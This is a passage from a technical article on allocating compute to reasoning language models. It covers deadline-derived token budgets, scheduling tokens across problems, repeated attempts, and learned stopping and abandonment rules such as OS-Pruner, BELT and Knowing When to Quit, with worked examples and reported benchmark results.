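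Whether multiplying the averages overstates or understates thinking's advantage depends on what the software does when an answer is late. The researchers rescored the same answers as if the software accepted the sample in that case. Under this rule, an answer adds value only by rejecting a sample that is probably bad. Thinking answers that rejected a sample took a median of 2.0 seconds, compared with 4.6 for those that accepted, so more of the useful answers came early than under the previous rule. Multiplying the averages therefore understated thinking's advantage at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds.

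The evidence was weaker for a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its regret was 0.062 in its fastest mode and 0.047 with thinking, a difference that the researchers' test didn't detect. They also couldn't detect any growth in thinking's advantage between 2.1 and 60 seconds. Sonnet answered well without thinking, and 87% of its thinking answers met the short deadline, so the choice of mode mattered less. The researchers also compared six configurations of four models, using both methods to choose the best one for various deadlines and sample values. The two choices had different net values in only 4 of 42 cases, and none of the differences was clearly larger than chance. A biased estimate can therefore lead to the right choice of model while overstating its value.

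### From a deadline to a token budget

If a model produces r tokens per second after its first token appears at time t₀, an answer of n tokens meets a deadline s only if

n ≤ r · (s − t₀)

Both r and t₀ depend on how busy the server is. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor and sent it 8 or 56 requests at once, with a 45-second deadline.

| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
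| Total output (tokens per second) | 140 | 438 |
| Speed of each thinking answer (tokens per second) | 35.8 | 17.4 |
| Average time to first token (seconds) | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| Largest answer that fits in 45 seconds (tokens) | about 1,500 | about 600 |
| Thinking answers that met the deadline | 79.2% | 1.4% |

At the higher load, the median thinking answer had about 1,260 tokens, twice what fitted within the time limit. The server's total output had tripled, so an operator who watched only that figure would have seen an improvement. Answers without thinking had seven tokens and always arrived in time. The formula is only a rough guide, because requests start at different times and run at different speeds. It predicted that 11% of thinking answers would be on time at high load, eight times the actual share.

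These were sudden bursts on a single machine, and an ordinary laboratory might spread its requests out. An earlier test with up to 56 simulated laboratories and thinking turned off never filled the server. Still, a token budget derived from a deadline is safe only if it uses a speed measured under the load the service will face.

The user can also hedge by requesting a thinking answer and a fast answer together, keeping the fast one as a provisional answer to use if the thinking one is late. When the researchers applied this rule to previously recorded answers, it beat the better single mode at each deadline by an average of 0.008 per decision, at 1.78 times the cost of thinking alone. A live trial with 600 samples showed a gain of 0.013, but the interval included zero.

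### Dividing tokens among several problems

A service usually has many problems to solve with one supply of compute, and deliberation scheduling is the task of dividing that supply among them. Boddy and Dean's robot courier, for instance, has to split its planning time between improving the order of its deliveries and planning the paths between them. It can plan a later path while it walks an earlier one, which may add no delay. Improving the order before setting out does delay the trip, so the courier should continue only while another second of planning shortens the trip by more than a second.

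With n problems and T tokens in all, the task is to choose t_1, …, t_n so that

q_1(t_1) + … + q_n(t_n)

is as large as possible while the t_i add up to T. If all the curves have diminishing returns, the best division gives every funded problem the same slope. Otherwise a scheduler could take a token from a problem with a flatter curve, give it to one with a steeper curve and gain accuracy at no cost.

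Suppose two problems follow Boddy and Dean's exponential curve, Q = 1 − e^(−λt), with λ = 2 per thousand tokens for the easy one and 0.5 for the hard one, and that 4,000 tokens are available. Equal slopes require

2 · e^(−2t₁) = 0.5 · e^(−0.5t₂)

Together with t₁ + t₂ = 4, this gives t₁ ≈ 1.35 and t₂ ≈ 2.65, so the easy problem gets about 1,350 tokens and the hard one about 2,650.

| Division | Easy problem | Hard problem | Expected number solved |
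|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 2,000 | 0.982 | 0.632 | 1.614 |
| 1,350 and 2,650 | 0.933 | 0.734 | 1.667 |

Under the equal split, accuracy would initially rise by 0.18 per thousand additional tokens on the hard problem and by 0.04 on the easy one. After the transfer, both rates are 0.13. A scheduler would reach the same division if it gave each problem tokens until its rate of gain fell to 0.13 per thousand.

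With a smaller total, the first 693 tokens should go to the easy problem, because its curve starts four times as steep as the hard problem's and the two slopes become equal only at that point. If the total is below 693 tokens, the hard problem should get nothing.

Dean and Boddy turned this into a procedure that gives out time in small slices, each to the problem whose curve is currently steepest. When deadlines differ, the procedure works backwards from the last one. If one answer is due in 10 seconds and another in 30, the final 20 seconds go to the second problem because only it can still benefit. The procedure then divides the first 10 seconds between the two, taking into account that the second problem's curve is flatter after those 20 seconds.

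### Why steps break the greedy rule

The slice-by-slice rule is greedy, meaning that it always takes the best immediate gain. It works when the first slice on a problem is the most valuable. It can fail on a single-problem profile that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, because the slices before the threshold add nothing. *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, by Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, gives an example in which two unfinished plans each need five more minutes of computation and both expire in six minutes. A planner that shares its time equally completes neither plan, but it could complete either one by working only on that plan.

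A scheduler that knows the thresholds could rank problems by value per token instead, but that can fail too. Suppose it has 4,000 tokens. One problem needs 1,000 tokens and is worth $2, and another needs all 4,000 and is worth $5. The first gives more value per token, but solving it leaves too few tokens for the second, so the scheduler ends with $2 instead of $5. This is the knapsack problem of choosing which items to carry under a weight limit. Shperberg and colleagues use it to prove that scheduling with step-shaped profiles is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. When profiles have diminishing returns, a fast exact method exists.

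When all problems are worth the same, most of the difficulty goes away, because it is optimal to give compute first to the problems that need the least. But nobody knows in advance how much each problem needs.

A scheduler that knows nothing about individual problems can still do better than an equal split. Qwen3.5-4B's benchmark profile on AIME rises slowly at first. The model solved 9% of problems with 8,000 tokens each and 34% with 16,000. Giving 16,000 tokens to a random half of the problems and skipping the rest would therefore solve about 17% with the same total number of tokens. When problems look alike, equal budgets are best only where the benchmark profile has diminishing returns.

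### Predicting how much a problem needs

To do better than this, a scheduler needs a forecast for each problem. In *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026) tried to make one before the model writes anything. They ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. For each of nearly 9,000 problems, they generated 100 reasoning traces and forced an answer after every 16 tokens, up to 256. The share of correct answers at each point gave a measured profile for that problem.

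They then trained small networks to predict the whole profile from the model's internal activity when it had only read the question. Predictions from the middle layers were best, with a correlation of 0.74 with the measured values. The scheduler gave every problem 16 tokens, then repeatedly gave 16 more to the problem with the largest predicted gain.

This beat equal budgets when the average was below about 96 tokens per problem. It became worse than equal budgets somewhere between 96 and 128 tokens, which the researchers attribute to prediction errors. Selection probably makes those errors more harmful through the winner's curse, because a scheduler that always picks the largest predicted gain will tend to pick problems whose gains the predictor has overestimated.

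A cruder forecast worked better. The researchers trained a classifier to label each problem easy, medium or hard, and measured an average profile for each label on the training problems, so that the software could set one budget per label. The classifier was right on 66% of the test problems, a modest improvement on the 59% it would have got right by always guessing "medium". Budgets based on its labels still beat those based on the fine-grained forecast at every average budget tested, and beat equal budgets at most of them. The largest gain over equal budgets was 7.9 percentage points for the same number of tokens.

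The greedy rule may explain some of the difference. It looks only 16 tokens ahead, so it can overlook a hard problem whose accuracy starts to rise much later. The three-label method, as formally defined, tries all 4,096 combinations of budgets and doesn't depend on diminishing returns, although the results section also describes a greedy version. The researchers also report closing more than half of the gap to an "oracle" that knows the true profiles. But the oracle used the greedy rule too, so the best possible accuracy may be higher than the oracle's.

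The allocations followed the pattern in the two-problem example. When the total budget was small, almost all of it went to easy problems. As it grew, medium problems got a share, and hard ones received substantial budgets only at the largest totals. A service whose hardest questions matter most would have to assign them a higher value, or the scheduler will give them almost no tokens whenever compute is short.

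The experiment used one small model, one benchmark, and budgets that are tiny by current standards. It does not show whether a question's text can predict the need for 50,000 tokens as opposed to 5,000. The method also requires either access to the model's internals or a trained classifier, plus enough traces of similar problems to measure the profiles.

### One long attempt or several short ones

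The same reasoning applies to a single problem, because a fresh attempt competes for tokens with a longer one. Suppose a checker can recognise a right answer, and an attempt of length L succeeds with probability q(L). If T tokens pay for T/L independent attempts, all of them fail with probability (1 − q(L))^(T/L). Shperberg and colleagues take logarithms of such failure probabilities so that separate attempts add up, which turns the task into ordinary deliberation scheduling. Here it means that the best length is the one that maximises

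−ln(1 − q(L)) / L

On the exponential curve this ratio is λ at every length, so one long attempt and several short ones do equally well. On a curve that starts slowly and then flattens, the best length lies in between. In the following invented example, a user has 32,000 tokens for one problem:

| Length of each attempt | Success rate of one attempt | Number of attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
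|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2% | 16 | 28% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 8 | 57% |
| 8,000 | 30% | 4 | 76% |
| 16,000 | 40% | 2 | 64% |
| 32,000 | 45% | 1 | 45% |

The calculation requires the problem's own profile, which can't be determined from a benchmark score. If the model never solves a problem at a given length, a second attempt of that length adds nothing, so the tokens are better used on a longer attempt or saved.

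Without a checker, the budget also has to cover choosing among the answers. *BOSS* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a hard cap for each problem on all the tokens the model reads or writes. After each attempt, the software returns an answer if one clearly dominates. If none does but recent attempts have produced few new answers, it shows the model two competing solutions and asks which is right, repeating the comparison with the solutions in random order. Otherwise it makes another attempt. It starts a call only if the remaining tokens would cover the call's maximum length, so it can't exceed the cap.

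The researchers tested this on two 2024 chat models, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1, and limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy on two of the four benchmarks. The third row gives the results when the software runs several attempts in parallel, stops when the first few finish, and takes a vote among those.

| Method | MATH, 2,000 tokens | MATH, 4,000 | MATH, 8,000 | GPQA-Diamond, 2,000 | GPQA-Diamond, 4,000 | GPQA-Diamond, 8,000 |
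|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 51.9% | 51.9% | 51.9% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| Repeated attempts, majority vote | 54.7% | 56.6% | 58.0% | 33.1% | 35.7% | 37.0% |
| Parallel attempts, vote among the first to finish | 55.0% | 57.1% | 58.7% | 33.4% | 35.9% | 37.5% |
| BOSS | 56.1% | 59.4% | 61.3% | 34.4% | 39.5% | 42.3% |

BOSS had the highest accuracy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, benchmark and cap. To test whether its comparisons caused the improvement, Chang and colleagues applied different selection methods to the same attempts by the 8-billion-parameter model under the 4,000-token cap. Across the four benchmarks, voting averaged 58.4% accuracy and the BOSS comparisons 60.5%. The comparisons chose the right answer in 25% of cases where the vote was wrong but the right answer was among the attempts, and chose a wrong answer in 2.2% of cases where the vote was right.

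Comparisons use many tokens because the model has to read the question and both solutions each time. A competing method that fixes in advance how many tokens go to comparisons scored 51.8% on MATH with 2,000 tokens, no better than a single attempt. BOSS made comparisons on 32% of problems with a cap of 2,000 tokens and on 94% with a cap of 8,000.

The advantage also depends on how many tokens each method uses. Several competing methods stop before reaching the cap, while BOSS used 3,947 of 4,000 tokens on average. When the researchers matched average use at about 2,500 tokens, voting with early stopping, which stops once the answers agree, led by 0.2 points. At about 3,100 tokens, BOSS was 0.3 points ahead of a method that adapts the length of its reasoning, and at 3,850 it was 1.4 points ahead of the best fixed schedule. For a user who pays per token and has a small budget, voting with early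 stopping is about as good as BOSS and much simpler.

These experiments give little evidence about whether one long attempt would have done better, since no attempt could exceed 1,024 tokens and the models were not trained to reason at length. Other results are mixed. Repeated short attempts beat one thinking run in Nie and colleagues' test on MATH-500, but longer reasoning beat repetition on the unit distance problem. A user can settle the question for a particular kind of problem by running a sample of such problems several times at two or three lengths and comparing the methods at equal total tokens.

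## Deciding during a run whether to stop

A budget set in advance gives a run the same allowance whether it reached an answer early or is still far from one. A stopping rule instead uses what the run has produced so far to compare, at each check, the value of answering now with the value of continuing. The theory of such rules is older than reasoning models and assumes that a program can measure the quality of its current answer. Most work on language models tries to avoid that assumption.

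### The one-step rule

The simplest rule looks only at the next step. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, write the marginal value of computation as

M = Σ_j Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt) · U(q_j, t + Δt) − U(q_i, t)

U(q, t) is the utility of having an answer of quality q at time t. The probabilities are the dynamic performance profile, which forecasts future quality from current quality. The sum is the expected utility after one more step, and the last term is the utility of stopping now. Under the one-step rule, the run continues while M is positive.

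With a token price λ, the rule continues a reasoning model's run as long as the next step is expected to raise the chance of a right answer by more than its tokens cost. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a block of 1,000 tokens costs 0.02. If another block would raise the chance from 0.50 to 0.55, the gain minus the token cost, M, is 0.03 and the run continues. If it would raise the chance from 0.80 to 0.81, M is −0.01 and the run stops.

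Hansen and Zilberstein prove that this rule is optimal under three conditions. Quality must never fall, calculating M must take negligible time, and once M is zero or negative it must stay so at every later time and higher quality. The third condition is easier to check when utility is the value of the answer minus a penalty for time. It then holds if the expected gain from a step never grows as quality rises (diminishing returns) and the penalty for a step never falls as time passes (a linear or convex time penalty). If one step isn't worth taking, every later step then gains no more and has at least as large a penalty, so continuing can't make up the loss.

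A constant token price meets the cost condition. The quality condition fails on step-shaped profiles, which can also defeat greedy scheduling. Suppose each block costs 0.1:

| Blocks | Chance of a right answer | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The first block adds nothing and has a penalty of 0.1, so under the one-step rule the model answers immediately, for a value of 0.2. Running both blocks has a value of 0.6. The age problem that Dong and colleagues traced followed a similar pattern.

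A longer step would fix this example, because a step of two blocks has M = 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4. But the rule could no longer stop a run after one block, and different problems need different step lengths.

Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, measured the loss from stopping too early. They ran a tour-improving algorithm on maps of 50 to 90 cities, with 50 maps of each size, and checked its progress about every tenth of a second. They set the penalty for time so that neither stopping immediately nor running to the end was best, which meant a poor rule could lose a lot of utility. With a performance profile compiled in advance, the one-step rule lost between 34% and 57% of the utility on average, depending on the number of cities, while a rule that looked further ahead lost between 2% and 4%. Forecasting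 each run by fitting a curve to its solution quality so far cut the one-step rule's loss to between 14% and 37%, and the look-ahead rule's to less than 2%.

### Working backwards from the last step

Hansen and Zilberstein's look-ahead method is dynamic programming, which solves the last decision first and then works backwards. The value of being at quality q_i at time t is

V(q_i, t) = max { U(q_i, t), Σ_j Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt) · V(q_j, t + Δt) }

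The first term is the value of stopping, and the second is the value of continuing and then deciding optimally. The program has to stop at the last time step, so V is known there. The formula then gives V for each earlier step in turn, back to the start.

Suppose a run is in one of two states. In state L, an immediate answer is right with probability 0.3, and in state H with probability 0.9. Each additional block of reasoning carries a penalty of 0.05. It moves a run from L to H with probability 0.4, and from H back to L with probability 0.05, for example when the model abandons a right answer. The run is now in L, at most three blocks remain, and the program can detect which state the run is in.

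With one block left, continuing from L is worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.49, and answering is worth 0.3. Continuing from H is worth 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.82, and answering is worth 0.9. So with one block left, the value of being in L is 0.49 and the value of being in H is 0.9. With two blocks left, continuing from L is worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.604. The full table is:

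| Blocks left | L: answer now | L: continue | H: answer now | H: continue | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.672 | 0.900 | 0.835 | Continue in L, answer in H |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.604 | 0.900 | 0.830 | Continue in L, answer in H |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.490 | 0.900 | 0.820 | Continue in L, answer in H |
| 0 | 0.300 | – | 0.900 | – | Answer |

The policy is therefore worth 0.672. Without checks, the chance of being in H after one, two and three blocks is 0.40, 0.62 and 0.741, so runs of those fixed lengths are worth 0.490, 0.572 and 0.595 after the deduction for tokens used. The policy beats the best of these, the three-block run, while using an average of only 1.96 blocks. It is also more accurate (77.0% against 74.5%) because a run that reaches H stops before it can fall back to L.

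Calculating the policy takes a number of operations proportional to m²n, where m is the number of quality levels and n the number of time steps. The program does this once, before any run, and during a run only looks up the current quality and time in the table.

The one-step rule would make the same decisions here, because a block gains 0.24 from L and the penalty for running it is only 0.05. The two methods differ in the earlier example with chances of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. A single block gains nothing there, so the one-step rule stops at the start. Dynamic programming also stops if only one block is available, but continues if two are.

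That example also shows that the program has to observe more than the current quality. Quality is 0.2 both before and after the first block, but running one more block is worthwhile only after the first. Hansen and Zilberstein's optimality proof assumes that future quality depends only on current quality, which is not true here. They say that quality is usually enough for a good forecast, but they allow the state to include any other feature of the computation. For a reasoning model, the state should at least include how much reasoning the run has already done.

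### What a check costs

Checking can use time or tokens, so Hansen and Zilberstein extend the policy so that each decision sets how much longer to run and whether to then check or stop without checking. The program subtracts a penalty C for each check the policy includes.

In the example, a run that is checked after every block always has a check after the first block, and has another after the second block 60% of the time, when the first check finds it still in L. It must answer after the third block, so it needs no check there. That makes 1.6 checks on average, and together they add 0.672 − 0.595 = 0.078 before any deduction for the checks themselves. Checking after every block therefore beats the best fixed length as long as the deduction per check is less than about 0.049.

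When checks are expensive, a single check can be better:

| Cost of a check | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.032 | Check after the first block and, if still in L, after the second | 0.672 − 1.6C |
| 0.032 to 0.059 | Check after the first block and, if still in L, run the other two | 0.653 − C |
| Above 0.059 | Run three blocks without checking | 0.595 |

A check would have to use about as many tokens as a whole block of reasoning before it stopped being worthwhile. A provisional answer usually takes far fewer, so for a reasoning model, the tokens a check uses are a smaller problem than how little information it provides.

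### When the program can't see the quality

A provisional answer of 204 doesn't show whether the run is in L or H. The program has to infer the state from imperfect signals, which makes monitoring less valuable even if collecting them takes no extra compute.

Suppose that each check in the example identifies the state correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. The program can no longer observe the state directly, so it uses the probability of being in H, updated by Bayes' rule after each check. After one block this probability is 0.4, and a reading of H raises it to 0.32/0.44, or 0.73. Answering is then worth 0.736 and continuing is worth 0.748, so the program does better to continue even when the first check gives H. The best plan is to run two blocks whatever the first check gives, answer if the second check gives H, and otherwise run the third block. This plan is worth 0.620,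 so its advantage over a fixed length is only about a third of the advantage with perfect checks.

Stopping methods for language models use three kinds of signal: the model's confidence in its answer, whether successive provisional answers agree, and the model's internal activations. Agreement can be misleading. In the age problem, a rule that stopped at the first repeated answer would have returned 99 instead of 109.

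*Settle* (2026) uses agreement only to prepare training examples. It takes a finished trace, forces provisional answers at successive points, and labels an answer stable if it matches every later one, including the final answer. In the age problem, the first 99 is unstable, and the answers from 512 tokens onwards are stable. The model then learns to produce its usual end-of-thinking marker at stable points and to continue at earlier ones, while a penalty keeps its other predictions close to the original model's. This training needs no answer key because the labels come from the model's own answers. It also sensibly teaches the model to stop on wrong answers that more tokens wouldn't have corrected.

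*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents, which have to decide when to stop thinking and act. A small added component, the stop head, sets the probability p_t of stopping at checkpoint t if the run gets that far. Its training maximises

J = Σ_t q_t · γ^t · y_t, where q_t = p_t · Π_(j<t) (1 − p_j)

Here y_t scores the action the agent would take at checkpoint t against a reference action, and q_t is the probability that the run stops there. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so waiting reduces the reward. At γ = 0.95, the reward for a matching action is 0.86 at the third checkpoint and 0.74 at the sixth. The stop head receives γ as an input, so one trained head can serve users who weigh token use differently.

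### Learning the policy from recorded runs

Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, use a similar objective with an explicit token price, and train it on mathematics. Their method has four steps:

1. A reasoning model, which stays unchanged, writes traces for about 40,000 problems. The researchers drop any trace that doesn't finish within 15,000 tokens.
2. Software forces an answer after each paragraph and marks it, which gives A_i, equal to 1 or 0, for every paragraph i.
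3. Stopping after paragraph i earns A_i − λL_i, where L_i is the number of tokens up to that point.
4. A small added network reads the model's activations at the end of each paragraph and outputs a probability of stopping. Training adjusts it to maximise the expected reward.

Suppose a trace has three paragraphs of 500 tokens, its forced answers are wrong, right and right, and λ is 0.0001. The rewards for stopping after each paragraph are −0.05, 0.90 and 0.85. If the network stops with probability 0.1 after the first paragraph and 0.5 after the second, the run ends after the three paragraphs with probabilities 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, and the expected reward is 0.78. Raising the second probability to 0.9 increases the expected reward to 0.80. This improvement can be calculated exactly during training without generating new text, because the trace and the correctness of its forced answers are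 already recorded.

Many earlier methods train a classifier to estimate whether the current answer is right, and stop when the estimate passes a threshold. Ehab and colleagues prove that the best such threshold can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal policy, even if the estimates are perfect. Their proof uses two equally likely situations in which the current answer has the same small chance ε of being right. In the first, the answer is certain to be right after one more token, while in the second, the model writes M more tokens and is certain to be wrong. A threshold rule makes the same decision in both because it uses only the chance that the current answer is right.

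With λ = 0.001, ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, the optimal policy continues in the first situation and stops in the second, for an average value of ½ × 0.999 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.5045. A threshold that stops in both averages 0.01, and one that continues in both averages ½ × 0.999 − ½ × 1.0, slightly below zero. The optimal policy therefore achieves about 50 times the value of the best threshold, and the ratio grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The theorem describes a worst case, so experiments are needed to measure how much thresholds lose on real runs.

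The researchers tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with 16 solutions per problem. Averaged over GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, it scored 71.9% with 3,786 reasoning tokens. At nearly the same length, a correctness threshold scored 67.9%. *FlashThink*, an earlier method in which a second model judges whether the reasoning is sufficient, scored 70.0%. The results at four token prices were:

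| Token price λ | GSM8K accuracy and tokens | MATH-500 accuracy and tokens | AIME accuracy and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 88.7%, 1,219 | 77.4%, 3,377 | 48.0%, 9,873 |
| 0 | 88.3%, 658 | 81.3%, 2,114 | 47.1%, 9,190 |
| 0.00001 | 88.3%, 563 | 81.0%, 1,887 | 45.7%, 8,561 |
| 0.00005 | 88.0%, 496 | 80.1%, 1,593 | 41.2%, 6,412 |
| 0.0001 | 87.8%, 480 | 78.1%, 1,325 | 33.0%, 3,516 |

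The lower AIME accuracy at high token penalties (λ) partly reflects the trade-off the user chose. At λ = 0.0001, the penalty for 10,000 tokens equals the reward for a correct answer, so few AIME problems are worth finishing. But the headline result, a 20% to 60% reduction in length with little loss of accuracy, depends on choosing a different λ for each benchmark after seeing the test scores. The paper reports that the same policy shortened GSM8K runs by 59% and AIME runs by only 7%, but its tables show that the first figure comes from λ = 0.00005 and the second from λ = 0. At λ = 0.00005, AIME runs were 35% shorter and accuracy fell by nearly seven points.

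The gain on MATH-500 also depends on how the researchers elicited the final answer. They added the opening of an answer box, so the model had to answer at once. Without early stopping, the model's accuracy was 77.4% with the answer box and 91.8% when it could write freely after its thinking phase. On some problems, such as multiplying polynomials, the model only recalls the method while thinking and does the work while writing the answer. Early stopping at λ = 0 raised accuracy by 3.9 points with the answer box but lowered it by 3.3 points with free answers.

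When its thinking was interrupted, the model also continued reasoning in its answer. On AIME at λ = 0.0001, its thinking shrank to 3,601 tokens but its answers grew to 5,220, so the total fell by 14% instead of the 64% measured with forced answers. GPT-OSS-20B mostly answered in a few tokens when told to. But it was already concise, and at λ = 0.00002 the method reduced its token use by only 13%, with a loss of 1.2 points.

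### Predicting what more reasoning would change

OS-Pruner ties everything it learns to one token price, so the researchers trained a separate network for each price. Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, separate the forecast from the decision. What will happen if the model continues doesn't depend on what tokens cost, so a single forecast can serve every price. Their method, BELT, first trains a small network, called a probe, to read the activations of an unchanged model and estimate four probabilities:

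- *Now*: an immediate answer would be right.
- *End*: the answer would be right if the model finished on its own.
- *Later*: the answer would be right at some later check, even if the model then abandoned it.
- *Same*: an immediate answer would match the one at the end, whether right or wrong.

To train the probe, the software forces an answer after every four blocks of finished traces and records whether each of the four statements is true. These labels distinguish cases that a correctness estimate would merge:

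| What happens in the run | Now | End | Later | Same | Best decision if tokens are cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong now, right from the next check to the end | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Continue |
| Wrong now, right at the next check, then a different wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Continue to the next check |
| The same wrong answer to the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Stop |
| Right now, wrong from the next check to the end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stop |
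| Right now and at every later check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Stop |

The labels are unknown during a live run, so the probe supplies probabilities instead. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the probe and fit a stopping policy, a weighted sum of the probe's outputs, to maximise accuracy minus token cost. The policy can use either the four probabilities or the 768-number internal representation from which the probe calculates them. If the token price changes, a user can refit the weights without a GPU or just move the stopping threshold.

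The researchers trained the probes on mathematics problems for two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo-3-7B-Think, and tested them on five other sets of mathematics problems. The table shows how many tokens early stopping saved compared with letting each model finish:

| Model and method | Saved with no loss of accuracy | Saved with a loss of one point |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, BELT | 41% | 46% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, OS-Pruner | 26% | 45% |
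| OLMo-3-7B-Think, BELT | 51% | 54% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, OS-Pruner | 46% | 50% |

The difference in the first column for Qwen3 is unreliable because OS-Pruner's savings there had a standard deviation of 22 points across training runs. The two methods were about equal on that model when a one-point loss was allowed. BELT needed one trained network, while OS-Pruner needed five, one for each compute penalty.

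The 41% and 51% savings also involve some hindsight, because the researchers tested each method at many settings on the test problems, then reported the saving at which accuracy matched an uninterrupted run. A user has to choose the setting beforehand. When the researchers chose it on separate development problems and allowed a one-point loss in accuracy, BELT saved 41% to 44% of tokens on mathematics with Qwen3, and the loss stayed within one point in all three training runs.

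*Now* and *End* provide most of the benefit. With a penalty of 0.00002 per token, training the probe on all four outcomes gave an average utility of 0.666, compared with 0.659 for *Now* and *End* alone. Adding *Later* to these two saved another 1.7 to 2.0 percentage points of tokens at the same accuracy. When the penalty is low, run length has the largest fitted weight and the policy rarely stops. The policy stops wherever finishing isn't expected to improve on the current answer when the penalty is high.

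Ni and colleagues also explain why training directly on the final utility can fail. The training signal at each check is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the probability of stopping there. If the network drifts towards always stopping or never stopping, this factor approaches zero and training can no longer correct it. When they trained their own probe this way from a random start, it ended up either always stopping or never stopping. Ehab and colleagues had a similar problem when the penalty per token was low, and avoided it by starting training with a high penalty and gradually lowering it. BELT's forecasts don't have this weakness, because a wrong forecast produces a strong correction whatever the policy does.

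The probe adds computation to every token, which is a monitoring cost in Hansen and Zilberstein's sense. For Qwen3-1.7B, it takes about 86 million arithmetic operations per token, compared with 348 million for OS-Pruner's network. The model itself needs roughly 3.4 billion, at two operations per parameter, so the probe adds about 2.5% to the model's computation.

The probes trained on mathematics also worked on other tasks. In ScienceWorld, a text game, BELT removed 85% of an agent's thinking without lowering its score, which suggests that most of that thinking was unnecessary. In ALFWorld, a game about household tasks, the agent succeeded in 33.6% of games with thinking and 4.5% without. BELT's estimated savings there at equal success ranged from nothing to 20%, depending on the version, and the uncertainties were nearly as large as the highest estimate.

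### Giving up

OS-Pruner and BELT always end with an answer, but sometimes a service would do better to abandon the run and pass the question to a person or a stronger model. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives that fallback a fixed value r between 0 and 1, where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Its rule abandons a run as soon as the estimated chance of a right final answer falls below r.

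A small probe reads the model's activations at every token and estimates the probability that the final answer will be right. Its training labels are simpler than BELT's, because every position in a trace gets the same label, which records whether that trace's final answer was right. If the probe is flexible enough and has enough training examples, its estimate approaches the true probability of success from that point.

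Given the true probability, the rule never does worse on average than always finishing, because it quits only when finishing is worth less than the fallback r. It also never does worse than deciding before the run starts. But it can do worse than waiting until a fixed later point to decide, because a run that looks hopeless may recover. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, the fallback is worth 0.4, the chance of success is 0.3, and the next block will show whether the run succeeds. The rule quits and gets 0.4. Continuing for one block and then choosing gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 before subtracting the value of the compute the block uses, so quitting now is right only if that compute is worth more than 0.18.

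If tokens were free and the estimates accurate, it would always be at least as good to wait until just before the final answer, when the program knows most. The reason to quit early is to save tokens, and Davidov and colleagues' objective doesn't put a price on them. Adding the fallback to the formula that Ehab and colleagues use would give a rule that compares all three choices:

V_i = max { A_i, r, E[V_(i+1)] − λ · (L_(i+1) − L_i) }

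Here A_i is the chance that an immediate answer is right. The program answers, gives up or continues, depending on which term is largest.

The researchers set a target for the share of runs to abandon and measured accuracy on the rest. They tested two 2024 models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3-mini, on GSM8K and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 43% of OlympiadBench when it answered everything. When the rule abandoned 90% of runs, 91% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. Phi-3-mini solved 16% when it answered everything. With 90% of runs abandoned, its accuracy was 64% with the rule and 34% with the best method that decided at a fixed point.

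Abandoning runs can raise accuracy on the remaining answers while reducing the total number correct. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B abandoned 90 of 100 OlympiadBench problems, it would get about 9 of the other 10 right, compared with 43 right if it answered all 100. Abandoning those 90 improves the overall result only if the fallback is worth more than (0.43 − 0.091)/0.9, or about 0.38, per problem. For the weaker Phi-3-mini, the threshold is 0.11. Counting the tokens saved would lower both thresholds.

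On average, the rule abandoned runs before their halfway point. When it abandoned 10% of runs, it saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as a method that refused questions before starting, and when it abandoned 90%, it saved 92% to 95% as many. A probe trained on GSM8K worked nearly as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench. Both models write fairly short solutions, though, so the experiments don't show how early a probe can detect failure in a run of tens of thousands of tokens.

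The probe ranked runs well, but its estimates weren't accurate probabilities. Davidov and colleagues therefore used held-out problems to choose a cut-off that would abandon a target share of runs, and the actual share was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. A user who knows the value of the fallback, say 0.4, can't use 0.4 as the cut-off without first measuring how often runs with each estimate succeed.

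## Testing a stopping rule against a fixed budget

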